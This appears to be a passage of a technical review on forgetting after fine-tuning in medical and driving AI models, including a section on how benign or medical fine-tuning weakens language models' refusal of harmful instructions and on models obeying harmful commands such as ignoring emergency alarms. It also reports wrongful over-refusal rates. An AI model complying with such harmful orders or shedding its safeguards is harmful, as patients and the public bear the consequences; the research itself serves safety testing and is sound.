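Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Spectral LoRA*, worked with a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. They adapted Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion weights, and called the result MedQwen. In place of one LoRA adapter, MedQwen has eight smaller ones and a router that picks two of them for each token. A layer computes

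$$h = (W_0 - W_{\mathrm{res}})\,x + \sum_{i\in S(x)} r_i(x)\,s\,B_iA_ix ,$$

where $S(x)$ is the chosen pair, $r_i(x)$ is the router's weight for adapter $i$, and $s$ is a fixed scale. Each adapter starts as a copy of a different part of the original weight matrix, scaled down. $W_{\mathrm{res}}$ is the average of what the adapters add at the start, so subtracting it keeps the new model close to the original one.

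To measure forgetting, Manzari and colleagues fine-tuned the model on eye images, then on questions about pathology slides, and retested it on the eye images. After 15 passes through the pathology data, performance on the eye images had fallen by over 50% with ordinary LoRA, over 20% with an earlier method that used several adapters, and about 5% with MedQwen.

It is unclear whether these drops are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. The introduction describes the LoRA loss as a share, while the results section mentions only a "drop of over 50%". If the LoRA model started at 88%, the finished MedQwen's score on the eye dataset, losing half of that would leave 44%, and losing 50 points would leave 38%. The original Qwen model scored 38% with no medical training, so either way LoRA would have lost most of what it had learned about eyes. For MedQwen, the two readings differ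 by less than one point.

It is less clear why MedQwen has this advantage. Manzari and colleagues counted how often the router chose each of the eight adapters across nine datasets, and found that it chose them about equally often. Training on pathology slides therefore probably changed the adapters that the eye images use, and MedQwen's advantage may depend more on how its adapters are initialized than on keeping the datasets apart.

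Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *CARL-CXR*, separated the datasets more strictly. They trained a system to detect 14 findings in chest X-rays, first on MIMIC-CXR (377,110 images) and then on CheXpert (224,316 images from different patients and machines). The main network stays frozen. Each dataset gets its own adapter and output layer, which are frozen before training on the next dataset begins.

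The X-rays have no dataset label, so the system must choose an adapter for each one. It runs the image through both adapters, and a small network called the selector estimates how well each result fits that adapter's own dataset. The system then uses the answer from the adapter with the better fit.

AUROC on MIMIC-CXR fell from 0.752 to 0.740 after training on CheXpert. AUROC is the probability that the system ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), AUROC fell about 11 times as much in the same training sequence.

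Because the first adapter was frozen, the drop of 0.012 almost certainly comes from images sent to the wrong adapter. The selector chose correctly for 75.0% of images. Always choosing MIMIC-CXR would be correct for about 63% if the test images came in the same proportions as the full collections. With the two datasets weighted equally, the selector's accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 50% for always choosing one dataset. Its mistakes probably had little effect because both adapters detect the same 14 findings. They would matter more if one adapter had been trained to detect a disease that the other had not.

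### Replay when a hospital cannot keep the images

Replay worked well in the segmentation study. Saqib and colleagues trained their model on all three datasets in turn and measured the average drop in Dice score on the first two. The drop was 0.75 with plain training, 0.21 when they kept 10% of the old training cases for replay, and 0.08 when they kept 25%. Replay requires someone to store the scans of about 80 patients for as long as the model needs updates.

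Privacy rules, data agreements and storage limits can all prevent developers and hospitals from replaying a model's original training scans. Even when a developer publishes a model, the patients' scans usually don't come with it. Mamalakis and colleagues plan to release Alcmaeon's weights, but to replay the training scans, a hospital would have to apply to the collections that hold them, and several require a data-use agreement.

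One alternative is to store features, the numbers a network computes from an image, instead of the image itself. Kavitha and colleagues replayed stored features from the first dataset while training the selector on the second. This raised the selector's accuracy, averaged equally over the two datasets, from 13.1% to 65.3%. The size of the improvement is hard to interpret, because 13.1% is far worse than always choosing the same dataset, and the version without replay may have had some other fault.

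Stored features remain valid only while the layers that produced them stay the same. The chest X-ray system therefore cannot improve its main network, which learned from everyday photographs, and this may be one reason its AUROC is only about 0.75. Stored features may also reveal patient data. Alcmaeon's task was to rebuild scans from a compressed code, so a hospital should check how much of an image someone could reconstruct from stored features before treating them as anonymous.

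The other alternative is to train a generator on the old scans and replay artificial ones. Alcmaeon includes a generator, which Mamalakis and colleagues tested on converting one type of MRI into another. The best combinations of models reached about 28 dB on the main tumour datasets, but results varied more on data from elsewhere. Like text that a language model generates for replay, artificial scans would probably include few rare diseases. A generator could also reproduce a real patient's scan almost exactly, which would bring back the privacy problem.

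The final test still needs real scans. If the old images can't leave a hospital, the developer can send each new version of the model there, and the hospital can run it on a local test set and return only the scores.

### Losses by disease and patient group

For a diagnostic model, the most useful measure of forgetting is the change in sensitivity, which is the share of people with a disease whom the model correctly flags. A hospital would want it separately for each disease and patient group. The forgetting results in these studies give something else:

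| Model | What the forgetting score covers | Where the old test cases came from |
|---|---|---|
| Alcmaeon, brain MRI | Quality of rebuilt scans, by group of scans | The same collections as the training scans |
| MedQwen, eye images | Overall accuracy | The same eye dataset |
| Segmentation model | Overlap, by type of tissue | Held-out cases from the same dataset |
| Chest X-ray system | Average over 14 findings | The same X-ray collection |

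An average AUROC loss of 0.012 over 14 findings could mean that AUROC stayed the same for 13 and fell by 0.168 for the other, from 0.75 to about 0.58. AUROC also doesn't determine sensitivity, which depends on the score at which the hospital raises an alert.

The segmentation study reports losses by type of tissue. With two pairs of layers added, Dice fell by 0.40 for the uterine wall, 0.28 for fibroids, 0.26 for the uterine cavity and 0.14 for cysts. The drop for cysts was the smallest in absolute terms, but a model trained only on the MRI task scored just 0.39 on them, so the loss was more than a third of that score, about the same proportion as for the cavity. Dice does not measure sensitivity, so a model could outline large fibroids a little better and miss small ones entirely without lowering its average.

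The groups of scans in the brain experiment differ in age and health, so their separate scores give some idea of which patients an update might affect. With EWC and no background, PSNR fell by 15.3 dB for healthy older people but by only 4.7 dB for the group from studies of development and psychiatric conditions. The error rose to about 34 times its previous level for the first group and three times for the second. Plain training without the background also hurt the older group most, lowering its PSNR by 11.3 dB. Including the background changed which group appeared to lose most. The older group then improved by 0.7 dB, while the development and psychiatric group lost 11.2 dB.

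Differences between groups may also come from the scanners or hospitals that supplied the data. Mamalakis and colleagues note that their model could have learned shortcuts specific to a scanner, site or population, and call for separate checks for such bias.

Using old test cases from the same source as the old training data separates forgetting from distribution shift, but it covers only places that supplied data. If the old model also worked well at a third hospital, the new model could lose that ability without any change in these scores, so the two versions should also be compared on scans from that hospital.

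None of the four studies had clinicians use a model before and after an update, or followed what happened to patients. The survival predictions used records of patients whose outcomes were already known. A small loss of overlap might make no difference to treatment, or it might shift the outline of a tumour that a surgeon plans to remove. To find out, researchers would have to give clinicians the same cases with each version's output and compare their decisions.

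## Whether medical training weakens refusal of harmful instructions

A medical model may stop refusing harmful instructions after an update, even if it reads scans and notes as well as before. Developers usually teach refusal late in training, so later fine-tuning could disturb it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that this can happen even when the new data is harmless. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers, and had a third model judge the replies to harmful requests. The share of harmful replies rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Higher learning rates generally made the increase larger.

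*Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief on the same experiments, recommended warning customers that a model's safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. However, Alpaca is not a medical dataset, and a hospital needs to know whether medical training also weakens safeguards.

### Fourteen medical models in a simulated hospital

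Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, had each of 72 language models control a simulated robot in a room with three patients, a nurse, a visitor and medical equipment. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, 30 in each of nine categories, such as ignoring an emergency alarm or giving one patient another's medicine. The model could respond with a robot command or refuse. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate, the share of responses that broke them, averaged 54.4% across the models.

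Fourteen of the models had medical training, and Nakao and Takemoto compared each with a general counterpart. The medical models' violation rate was lower by 0.034 on average, or 3.4 percentage points, and seven of the 14 pairs improved. The p-value was 0.451, so if medical training had no systematic effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about 45% of the time. The individual model families went in different directions:

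| Medical model | General family | Violation rate against counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Lower |
| Meditron3 | Llama 3.1 | Higher |
| OpenBioLLM | Llama 3 | Higher |
| Aloe | Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 | Higher |
| MedGemma, 4 billion weights | Gemma 3 | Higher |
| MedGemma, 27 billion weights | Gemma 3 | Lower |

Fourteen pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. If medical training weakened refusal in 70% of models like these, a simple test that counts only the direction of each change would find a significant result at the usual 5% level about 16% of the time, because it needs 12 of the 14 pairs to agree. Nakao and Takemoto's test is somewhat more sensitive because it also uses the size of each change. But several of the pairs share a developer or a general model family, so they provide less evidence than 14 unrelated pairs would.

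Many of the models also refused few harmful instructions already, which left little refusal for medical training to weaken. All 17 models in the Llama family had violation rates above 60%. Their average was 80.7%, so further violations of the principles could raise it by less than 20 points.

The small average change across the 14 models is little reassurance to a hospital, which will use a single model. The test also does not measure diagnostic accuracy, so a model that refuses all 270 instructions could still miss a stroke.

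### Whether the weaker models had anything to forget

A higher violation rate is evidence of forgetting only if the medical model started from a version that refused more often. Developers often release a pretrained version, which has had little or no safety training, alongside a chat version trained to refuse. Suppose the pretrained version has a violation rate of 95%, the chat version 60%, and the medical model 80%. Medical training raised the rate by 20 points if the developer started from the chat version, but lowered it by 15 points if the developer started from the pretrained version.

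Nakao and Takemoto name the model family each medical model was built from, but not whether its medical training began from the pretrained or the chat version. The higher rates for Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe therefore do not establish forgetting. To test for it, someone would have to identify each model's starting version and run the same 270 instructions on it.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, avoids this problem when it compares two II-Medical models with the Qwen3 models from which their developer fine-tuned them. The safety score (higher is safer) fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the model with 8 billion weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the one with 32 billion. This is better evidence of forgetting, although it covers only one developer's models, and part of the fall could come from poorer handling of Japanese.

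The size of the loss seems to depend on how the developer trains the model. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that fine-tuning did not reliably reduce unsafe answers to high-risk medical questions and sometimes made them more specific and usable. But one medical version of Llama 3.1 8B got only slightly worse.

### Exam questions and everyday instructions

The type of training data probably explains some of these differences. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. The original models had 8 to 32 billion weights and refused most harmful requests before fine-tuning. The researchers counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

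| Training data | Fine-tuned versions | Versions with weaker refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, everyday instructions | 30 | 30 |
| Dolly, everyday instructions | 30 | 27 |
| Code-Alpaca, programming instructions | 30 | 24 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 24 | 3 |
| MedQA, medical exam questions | 24 | 0 |

Training on medical exam questions never weakened refusal by this standard, and compliance with harmful instructions rose by at most 3.8 points. In Llama 3.1 8B, compliance rose from 0.7% to between 1.0% and 1.4% after training on MedQA, but reached 59.0% in one run on Alpaca. This is probably because models trained on Alpaca learn to answer all kinds of requests directly, while models trained on exam questions learn a narrow task that looks nothing like a harmful request. Medical assistants are also trained on conversations and open-ended instructions, which may resemble Alpaca more than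 an exam, but Cao and colleagues did not test such data.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports, in contrast, that ordinary LoRA training on the same exam dataset substantially weakened refusal in the same model. The two experiments used partly different harmful requests, and the amount of training may also matter. Cao and colleagues stopped after 200 steps. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) trained the older Llama 3 8B on mathematics for thousands of steps, and the share of its answers that were harmful on one test rose from 10.5% to 22.9%. Developers therefore cannot assume that training on exam questions will always leave refusal intact.

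Chance also affects how often a trained model complies with harmful requests. Cao and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset three times, changing only the random seed. The three versions differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Most released medical models come from a single final training run, so some of the differences between models in the simulated hospital could be due to chance. A developer who reuses a training recipe that previously produced a safe model still has to test the new one.

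### Refusing less while still detecting harm

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the models that refused less had lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. For each original model, they fitted a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that gives harmful requests high scores and harmless ones low scores. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. They measured the separation between the two groups of scores as

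$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score of harmful requests} - \text{mean score of harmless requests}}{\text{pooled standard deviation of the scores}} .$$

Dividing the new model's $d'$ by the original's gives the share of the separation that remains. Cao and colleagues measured this share at the last token of the request and again just before the model starts its answer.

At the end of the request, all 138 versions kept between 97% and 113% of the original internal separation between harmful and harmless requests, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the versions with weaker refusal kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others. The gap between the average scores had shrunk to about half its original size, and the scores had become more spread out. Across all the versions, larger increases in compliance went with less remaining separation just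 before the answer, with a rank correlation of −0.87.

Whether this counts as forgetting depends on whether the term includes lost behaviour as well as lost knowledge. Cao and colleagues reject the explanation that the model forgets the distinction between harmful and harmless. But a model that used to refuse and now complies has lost an earlier behaviour. Losing the refusal while keeping the distinction fits the wider evidence that knowledge can survive fine-tuning in a form the model no longer uses. It also suggests that a repair may not have to teach the model again what harm is.

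A probe can find information that the model does not use. Cao and colleagues make no claim about what causes the weaker refusals. Their harmful and harmless requests were easier to separate because they came from different collections. On requests from other collections, the versions with weaker refusal kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request, so some of the distinction may have faded there too.

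### Treating refusal as an earlier task

If refusal is a task the model learned earlier, methods that reduce forgetting should help preserve it. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested six such methods in *Unforgotten Safety*. They first trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful, so they knew the model had learned to refuse before they fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or programming.

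Three of the methods store safety examples. A-GEM uses them to correct training steps, as in the dialogue experiments, and refresh learning combines replay with a brief unlearning step. Dark experience replay (DER) also stores the original model's raw output scores for each example and minimises

$$L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\big\lVert f(x) - z \big\rVert^2 ,$$

averaged over the stored examples. Here $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $f(x)$ is the current model's output scores for a stored request $x$, and $z$ is the original model's scores for it.

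The other three methods, EWC, learning without forgetting (LwF) and MagMax, store no examples during fine-tuning. LwF keeps the model's internal representation of the new data close to the original one. MagMax merges models by keeping, for each weight, the larger of the changes made by safety training and by the new task.

| Method | Harmful answers after mathematics | Mathematics score | Harmful answers after programming | Programming score |
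|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8 | 46.4% | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0 | 0.5% | 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% | 22.0 | 0.0% | 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6 | 0.4% | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4 | 4.3% | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8 | 9.3% | 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8 | 8.7% | 8.5 |

The methods that stored safety examples almost eliminated harmful answers but lowered mathematics scores by two or three points. They needed only one safety example for every 20 examples of the new task. EWC again preserved one ability only by weakening the other. The model still gave many harmful answers after mathematics training, while after programming training it gave fewer but lost more than half its score.

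These results support replay as a remedy, but they do not prove that forgetting caused the harm, because training on refusals would also teach refusal to a model that had never learned it. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) cut a harm score from 2.37 to 1.19 by adding 150 carefully chosen refusals to 20,000 ordinary examples. It is unclear whether their starting model had any safety training to forget.

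The 66% figure is also a poor guide to commercial models. The safety training that Alssum and colleagues did was probably much lighter than a large company's, and most of the models that Cao and colleagues trained on mathematics continued to refuse harmful instructions.

Fang and colleagues tested replay with medical data. Because developers rarely publish their safety examples, the team had each model generate its own safety questions and answers, then corrected the unsafe answers. These examples made up a tenth of the training data, and the rest came from MedQA. Llama 3 then gave harmful answers to 0.70% of the test requests, compared with 4.78% after training on MedQA alone, and its exam accuracy hardly changed. For an older Mistral model, harmful answers fell from 41.0% to 13.1%, but exam accuracy also fell, from 56.9% to 52.7%. The comparison measures the benefit of replay, not the damage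 from medical training, because corrected answers can make a model safer than it was originally.

The choice of safety data strongly affects how often a model gives harmful answers after medical training. When Fang and colleagues replaced Llama 3's own corrected examples with BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, its rate of harmful answers rose to 31.1%.

Too much caution is also a risk. Alssum and colleagues measured how often models refused harmless requests that looked harmful, in runs where a tenth of the new data was harmful. After training on mathematics, models refused 1.3% of these requests with plain fine-tuning, 3.0% with LwF and 14.4% with DER. In a hospital, a question about a lethal dose may come from a doctor treating an overdose, so developers have to measure wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers.

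### Safety habits other than refusal

A medical model should also say when it is unsure and tell patients when they need urgent care. Refusal tests do not cover either behaviour. The simulated hospital includes orders to delay an emergency response, but it tests whether the model obeys, not whether it recognises an emergency that nobody has pointed out. Thede and colleagues found that instruction tuning can markedly change a model's default responses, which is a reason to test these behaviours separately.

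A developer could give the old and new versions the same patient descriptions and count the urgent cases in which only the old version advises immediate care. If the new version misses none of 300 urgent cases that the old version handled correctly, it probably misses fewer than 1% of similar cases. The set should also include non-urgent cases, because otherwise a model that sends everyone to the emergency department would pass. To test how well each version expresses uncertainty, the developer can compare how often each is right when it sounds confident.

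Both versions should answer in the format the product will use. Nakao and Takemoto warn that models may refuse less reliably when they have to produce structured commands, so a good result in ordinary chat may not apply to a robot or hospital software.

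## Driving models that report fewer rare hazards after fine-tuning

Developers of driving systems risk losing the knowledge they chose a pretrained model for. Most driving is routine, so even a large fleet records few examples of any one strange event. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has published a dataset of events that occur in less than 0.003% of daily driving, according to *FROST-Drive* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). A vision-language model has already learned from a huge collection of images and text what fires, floods and loose animals look like, and why people keep away from them.

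Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a system that checks only for free space might drive past. Waymo's vision-language model, which the company trained using Google's Gemini, can recognise the danger and prompt the car to turn round or take another route. But Waymo fine-tuned this model on its own driving data, which could weaken its ability to recognise such hazards.

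### Choosing a thousand rare scenes

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, measured this forgetting in published driving models. They merged 15 driving datasets into a pool of about 200,000 scenes with written annotations, and had a language model list the elements of each scene, such as vehicles, signs, animals and road conditions. They scored the rarity of an element $e$ as

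$$r(e) = \log\frac{N+\alpha}{n_e+\alpha} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $n_e$ is the number that contain the element, and $\alpha$ is a small constant that stops extremely rare terms from dominating. Suppose there are 200,000 images and $\alpha$ is small enough to ignore. With natural logarithms, an element in 150,000 of them scores 0.3, and an element in only 20 scores 9.2.

The score of a whole image is the sum over its elements, multiplied by a correction for crowded scenes:

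$$R = \Big(\sum_e r(e)\Big)\times\frac{k+1}{k\,(1-b+b\,n/\bar n)+1} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of objects in the image, $\bar n$ is the average number per image, and $k$ and $b$ set the strength of the correction. With $k = 1.5$ and $b = 0.75$, an image with the average number of objects keeps its full score, while one with twice as many keeps 69% of it. Without the correction, a street crowded with ordinary objects could rank above a quiet road with geese on it.

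Mao and colleagues took the top 1.25% of images, about 2,500. Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, wrote a new description and a list of noteworthy objects for each. People then corrected these and kept the 1,000 most challenging and unusual scenes.

This procedure suits the question because it finds scenes that are rare in driving data, and a model's ability to handle them probably comes mostly from pretraining. However, several of the tested models were trained on datasets from the same pool, so their training data may have included some of the test images. That would make their forgetting look milder than it is.

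### How the retention rate works

Each model looks at an image and names the noteworthy objects without any hints. A second language model, the judge, compares the answer with the reference list. It gives each listed object a score of 1 if the answer clearly reports it, 0.5 if the answer reports it vaguely, and 0 if the answer leaves it out. If the list contains a police officer, a rock and a kerb, and the model names the officer, mentions "something on the road" and says nothing about the kerb, it scores 50%. Mao and colleagues call the average over all objects the noteworthy objects' perception recall (NoPR). The Knowledge Retention Rate (KRR) compares this average after and before fine-tuning:

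$$\mathrm{KRR} = \frac{\mathrm{NoPR\ of\ the\ fine\text{-}tuned\ model}}{\mathrm{NoPR\ of\ the\ original\ model}} .$$

ReCogDrive-8B is a driving model built from InternVL3-8B, an open vision-language model with 8 billion weights. InternVL3-8B scored 55.2 and ReCogDrive scored 41.3, so ReCogDrive's KRR is 41.3/55.2, or 74.8% (the paper gives 74%). In one example, ReCogDrive missed kerbs and rocks that InternVL3-8B had reported, and planned an unsafe path.

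The other two tests on the same images showed little sign of this problem. ReCogDrive's score for describing the whole scene fell only from 66.8 to 65.0, and its score on questions about traffic rose from 42.4 to 45.5. A developer who saw only these results would probably have approved the new model.

A model with a KRR of 75% may report fewer than 75% of the objects it used to report, because some of those it reports now may be ones the original model missed. Finding the true share requires the kind of object-by-object comparison that Harmon and colleagues made with exam questions.

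### What the published models lost

The table gives the object scores of nine published models before and after fine-tuning, and the KRR calculated from them. BDD-X and DriveLM are driving datasets.

| Driving model | Original model | After fine-tuning | Points lost | KRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-8B | 55.2 | 41.3 | 13.9 | 75% |
| ReCogDrive-2B | 50.8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 71% |
| ImpromptuVLA-3B | 36.8 | 25.2 | 11.6 | 68% |
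| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 47.7 | 32.2 | 15.5 | 68% |
| Mini-InternVL, BDD-X | 37.1 | 19.8 | 17.3 | 53% |
| SafeAuto, DriveLM | 19.1 | 8.3 | 10.8 | 43% |
| Mini-InternVL, DriveLM | 37.1 | 13.3 | 23.8 | 36% |
| SafeAuto, BDD-X | 19.1 | 6.1 | 13.0 | 32% |
| WiseAD | 19.7 | 5.2 | 14.5 | 26% |

Two of these rates differ noticeably from those Mao and colleagues published. The paper gives 30% for WiseAD, but 5.2 divided by 19.7 is 26%. It gives 41.8% for the SafeAuto model trained on DriveLM, but the scores work out to 43%. Neither difference changes the finding that every model reported fewer rare objects than the model it was fine-tuned from.

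The KRR exaggerates the differences between models. ReCogDrive-8B and WiseAD lost almost the same number of points, but WiseAD's original model reported so little that a similar loss took away most of its score. The final score matters more on the road, and a model with a high KRR can still have a low final score. Even the best original model in the table left out a large share of the objects or reported them only vaguely.

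Mao and colleagues conclude that varied training data reduces forgetting, because ReCogDrive learned from 13 datasets and retained the most. They may be right, but ReCogDrive also differs from the other models in what was mixed into its driving data. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report in *ReCogDrive* that they added 665,000 general instruction examples to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. This works much like replay and could explain some of the retention.

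The number of datasets also poorly explains the differences lower in the table. Mini-InternVL kept more after training on BDD-X than on DriveLM, while SafeAuto kept more after training on DriveLM. Each of these four models was trained on a single dataset.

### LoRA and the Drive Expert Adapter

Mao and colleagues also fine-tuned six general models themselves, using LoRA and their own training set of 180,000 scenes.

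| Original model | Objects, before and after | KRR | Traffic questions, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | 26.2, 18.6 | 71% | 33.7, 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 36.8, 23.8 | 65% | 28.7, 22.3 |
| InternVL3 2B | 50.8, 30.8 | 61% | 31.5, 25.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 43.3, 25.1 | 58% | 35.9, 47.0 |
| InternVL2 1B | 35.6, 20.0 | 56% | 20.9, 23.2 |
| InternVL2 4B | 37.1, 16.0 | 43% | 30.0, 23.9 |

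Four of the six models also got worse at traffic questions, so they lost old abilities without gaining the new one, at least in rare scenes. A badly chosen learning rate could cause this, as it did in some of Joshi and colleagues' language-model experiments.

The paper's results for Qwen2.5-VL 3B hardly support its claim that LoRA retains more than full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. The KRR was 64.6% with LoRA and 64.3% with full fine-tuning, a difference of about two objects in every thousand. Full fine-tuning also raised the traffic score to 35.4, whereas LoRA lowered it. InternVL3 2B kept 61% with LoRA but 71% when Li and colleagues turned it into ReCogDrive-2B, though the training data differed.

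The Drive Expert Adapter is Mao and colleagues' proposed remedy. It leaves the original weights alone and handles each question in four steps:

1. It computes a numerical summary of the question and uses this to select from a set of learned prompts. These prompts consist of trained numbers instead of words, and each one suits a family of questions.
2. It places the selected prompt in front of the question.
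3. A small network reads the result, together with cues such as visibility and traffic density, and chooses among several LoRA adapters that specialise in different driving situations.
4. The frozen model and the chosen adapters together produce the answer.

The next table compares the methods on Qwen2.5-VL 3B.

| Training | Objects | KRR | Traffic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | – | 28.7 |
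| Full fine-tuning | 23.6 | 64.3% | 35.4 |
| One LoRA adapter | 23.8 | 64.6% | 22.3 |
| Specialised adapters only | 27.4 | 74.4% | 35.0 |
| Drive Expert Adapter | 29.0 | 79.0% | 41.0 |

The Drive Expert Adapter was the best of these methods at both tasks. Mao and colleagues describe it as moving the adaptation from the weights to the prompt, but its specialised adapters account for about two thirds of its improvement in KRR over a single LoRA adapter. When trained on a different dataset, ImpromptuVLA's, the Drive Expert Adapter kept 76%, compared with 68% for ImpromptuVLA-3B.

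It still lost a fifth of the original object score, because every answer passes through some of the new adapters. A developer could also run the unmodified model on the same image and combine its hazard reports with the driving model's, if the car's computer is fast enough to run both models.

### When a model leaves an object out of its answer

A model that has learned to answer briefly may detect an object but not mention it, which the KRR counts as lost knowledge. *SEFE* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in answer style "superficial forgetting" and a real loss of knowledge "essential forgetting". In its experiments, a vision-language model trained on eight tasks in turn with ordinary full fine-tuning ended at 2.95% on multiple-choice science questions. A model that had forgotten the science but still chose a letter would have scored much higher by guessing, so most of the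 failures must have come from the form of the answers.

In *Continual Instruction Tuning for Large Multimodal Models* (2023), a model trained to caption pictures gave shorter but still roughly correct descriptions after further training on short answers. Much of the data for driving models also consists of questions with short answers. Such data may teach a model to mention only what affects the car's next move. If so, the developer may have wanted the model to leave out geese beside the road.

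Asking about each object directly would help separate the two kinds of forgetting. If a model omits a rock from its list but answers correctly when asked whether there is a rock in the road, it can still recognise rocks. The test also needs questions about absent objects, to catch a model that always answers yes.

Leaving a hazard out of the model's text can matter less if the car's planner does not rely on that text. ReCogDrive's planner uses the vision-language model's internal numbers, so a hazard missing from the text could still influence the path. A hazard that does appear in the text may also have no effect on the path. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning text of NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5 with instructions that contradicted the scene, including one to brake at once for a red light, and the planned path stayed the same. They tried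 this on only one scene, but the result is a reason to test the car's driving as well as the model's text.

The scores may also be biased, because Qwen models both drafted the reference lists and scored the answers. Mao and colleagues repeated the scoring with judges from Google and OpenAI and got nearly the same ranking of driving models, so bias towards Qwen's wording is unlikely to explain the results. All the judges could still share another bias, such as scoring long answers too highly. A developer can check for this by having people score a few hundred answers.

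### A second test, without a judge

Chembu and colleagues used yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions so that their main accuracy score would not depend on the judge. Their 7,285 questions cover which visible things affect the car and what would happen if the scene changed, for example whether the car would still go if the light were red. They compared four driving models with general models of the same family.

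| Driving model | General model's accuracy | Driving model's accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenREAD | 66.0% | 63.8% | −2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 62.9% | 54.3% | −8.7 |
| UniDrive-VLA | 66.0% | 54.9% | −11.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 70.6% | 36.9% | −33.7 |

Guessing would score 45.8%, so ReCogDrive beat chance by only about half as much as the general model did. Some of that gap may not come from fine-tuning, because ReCogDrive started from InternVL3 but was compared with the newer InternVL3.5.

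When asked whether a conspicuous but irrelevant object affected the car, Alpamayo was right only 17% of the time. The questions had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 50%. A score this far below chance suggests a problem with the form of the model's answers or a habit of choosing the wrong one. Chembu and colleagues also marked an answer wrong if their software could not read it. The 33.7-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much knowledge the model lost.

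ReCogDrive did better than the general model on questions about objects that were affecting the car (69.9% against 64.7%). It did worse on objects that could soon affect the car, such as a pedestrian waiting at a crossing (48.6% against 56.7%), and much worse on irrelevant objects (45.9% against 64.3%). Failing to allow for the pedestrian could cause a collision, whereas treating an irrelevant object, such as a parked van, as important may only make the car too cautious.

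Chembu and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning rewards explain why some models lost more than others. OpenREAD's training rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, while Alpamayo's training rewarded reasoning that matched the planned path. ReCogDrive's developers froze the vision-language model during reinforcement learning, so its loss must have come from the earlier supervised training. This explanation rests on three models that differ in many other ways, and nobody retrained any of them with a different reward.

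### General abilities before and after driving training

In *AutoMoT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a driving system that uses a pretrained model's knowledge without changing the model. A frozen copy of Qwen3-VL, with 4 billion weights, interprets the scene. A new network with 1.6 billion weights plans the path, using the frozen model's internal results at every layer.

Huang and colleagues tested what this design avoided by fine-tuning the pretrained part on two sets of driving questions and comparing it with the frozen version. This comparison is cleaner than one between published models because both versions start from the same weights.

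| Test | Frozen | Fine-tuned on driving |
|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes (LingoQA) | 67.0 | 67.2 |
| Planning in hypothetical situations (OmniDrive) | 18.2 | 67.8 |
| Science questions (ScienceQA) | 88.6 | 87.8 |
| Questions about charts (FigureQA) | 97.6 | 91.2 |
| Counting objects (TallyQA) | 81.4 | 52.4 |
| Reading infographics (InfographicVQA) | 89.3 | 50.2 |
| Photos taken by blind people (VizWiz) | 75.6 | 50.2 |

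Fine-tuning barely changed the model's understanding of driving scenes and greatly improved its planning, but three of the five general abilities fell by 25 to 39 points. The loss in counting seems most relevant to driving, because a car may need to notice a second child following the first across the road.

Huang and colleagues interpret the losses as damage to complex reasoning, but answer style could again be part of the cause. Scores held up on the two general tests with simple sets of possible answers and fell on the three that require the model to produce its own answers. Joshi and colleagues saw the same division in language models. The table lists a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) only for the frozen version, so the two versions may not have received the same instructions.

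ReCogDrive scored 69.6 on the counting test and 75.8 on the infographics test, well above the fine-tuned model in the table. The comparison is rough because ReCogDrive was built from a different original model, but its higher scores are what we would expect if the 665,000 general examples had helped.

### Whether the car drives worse

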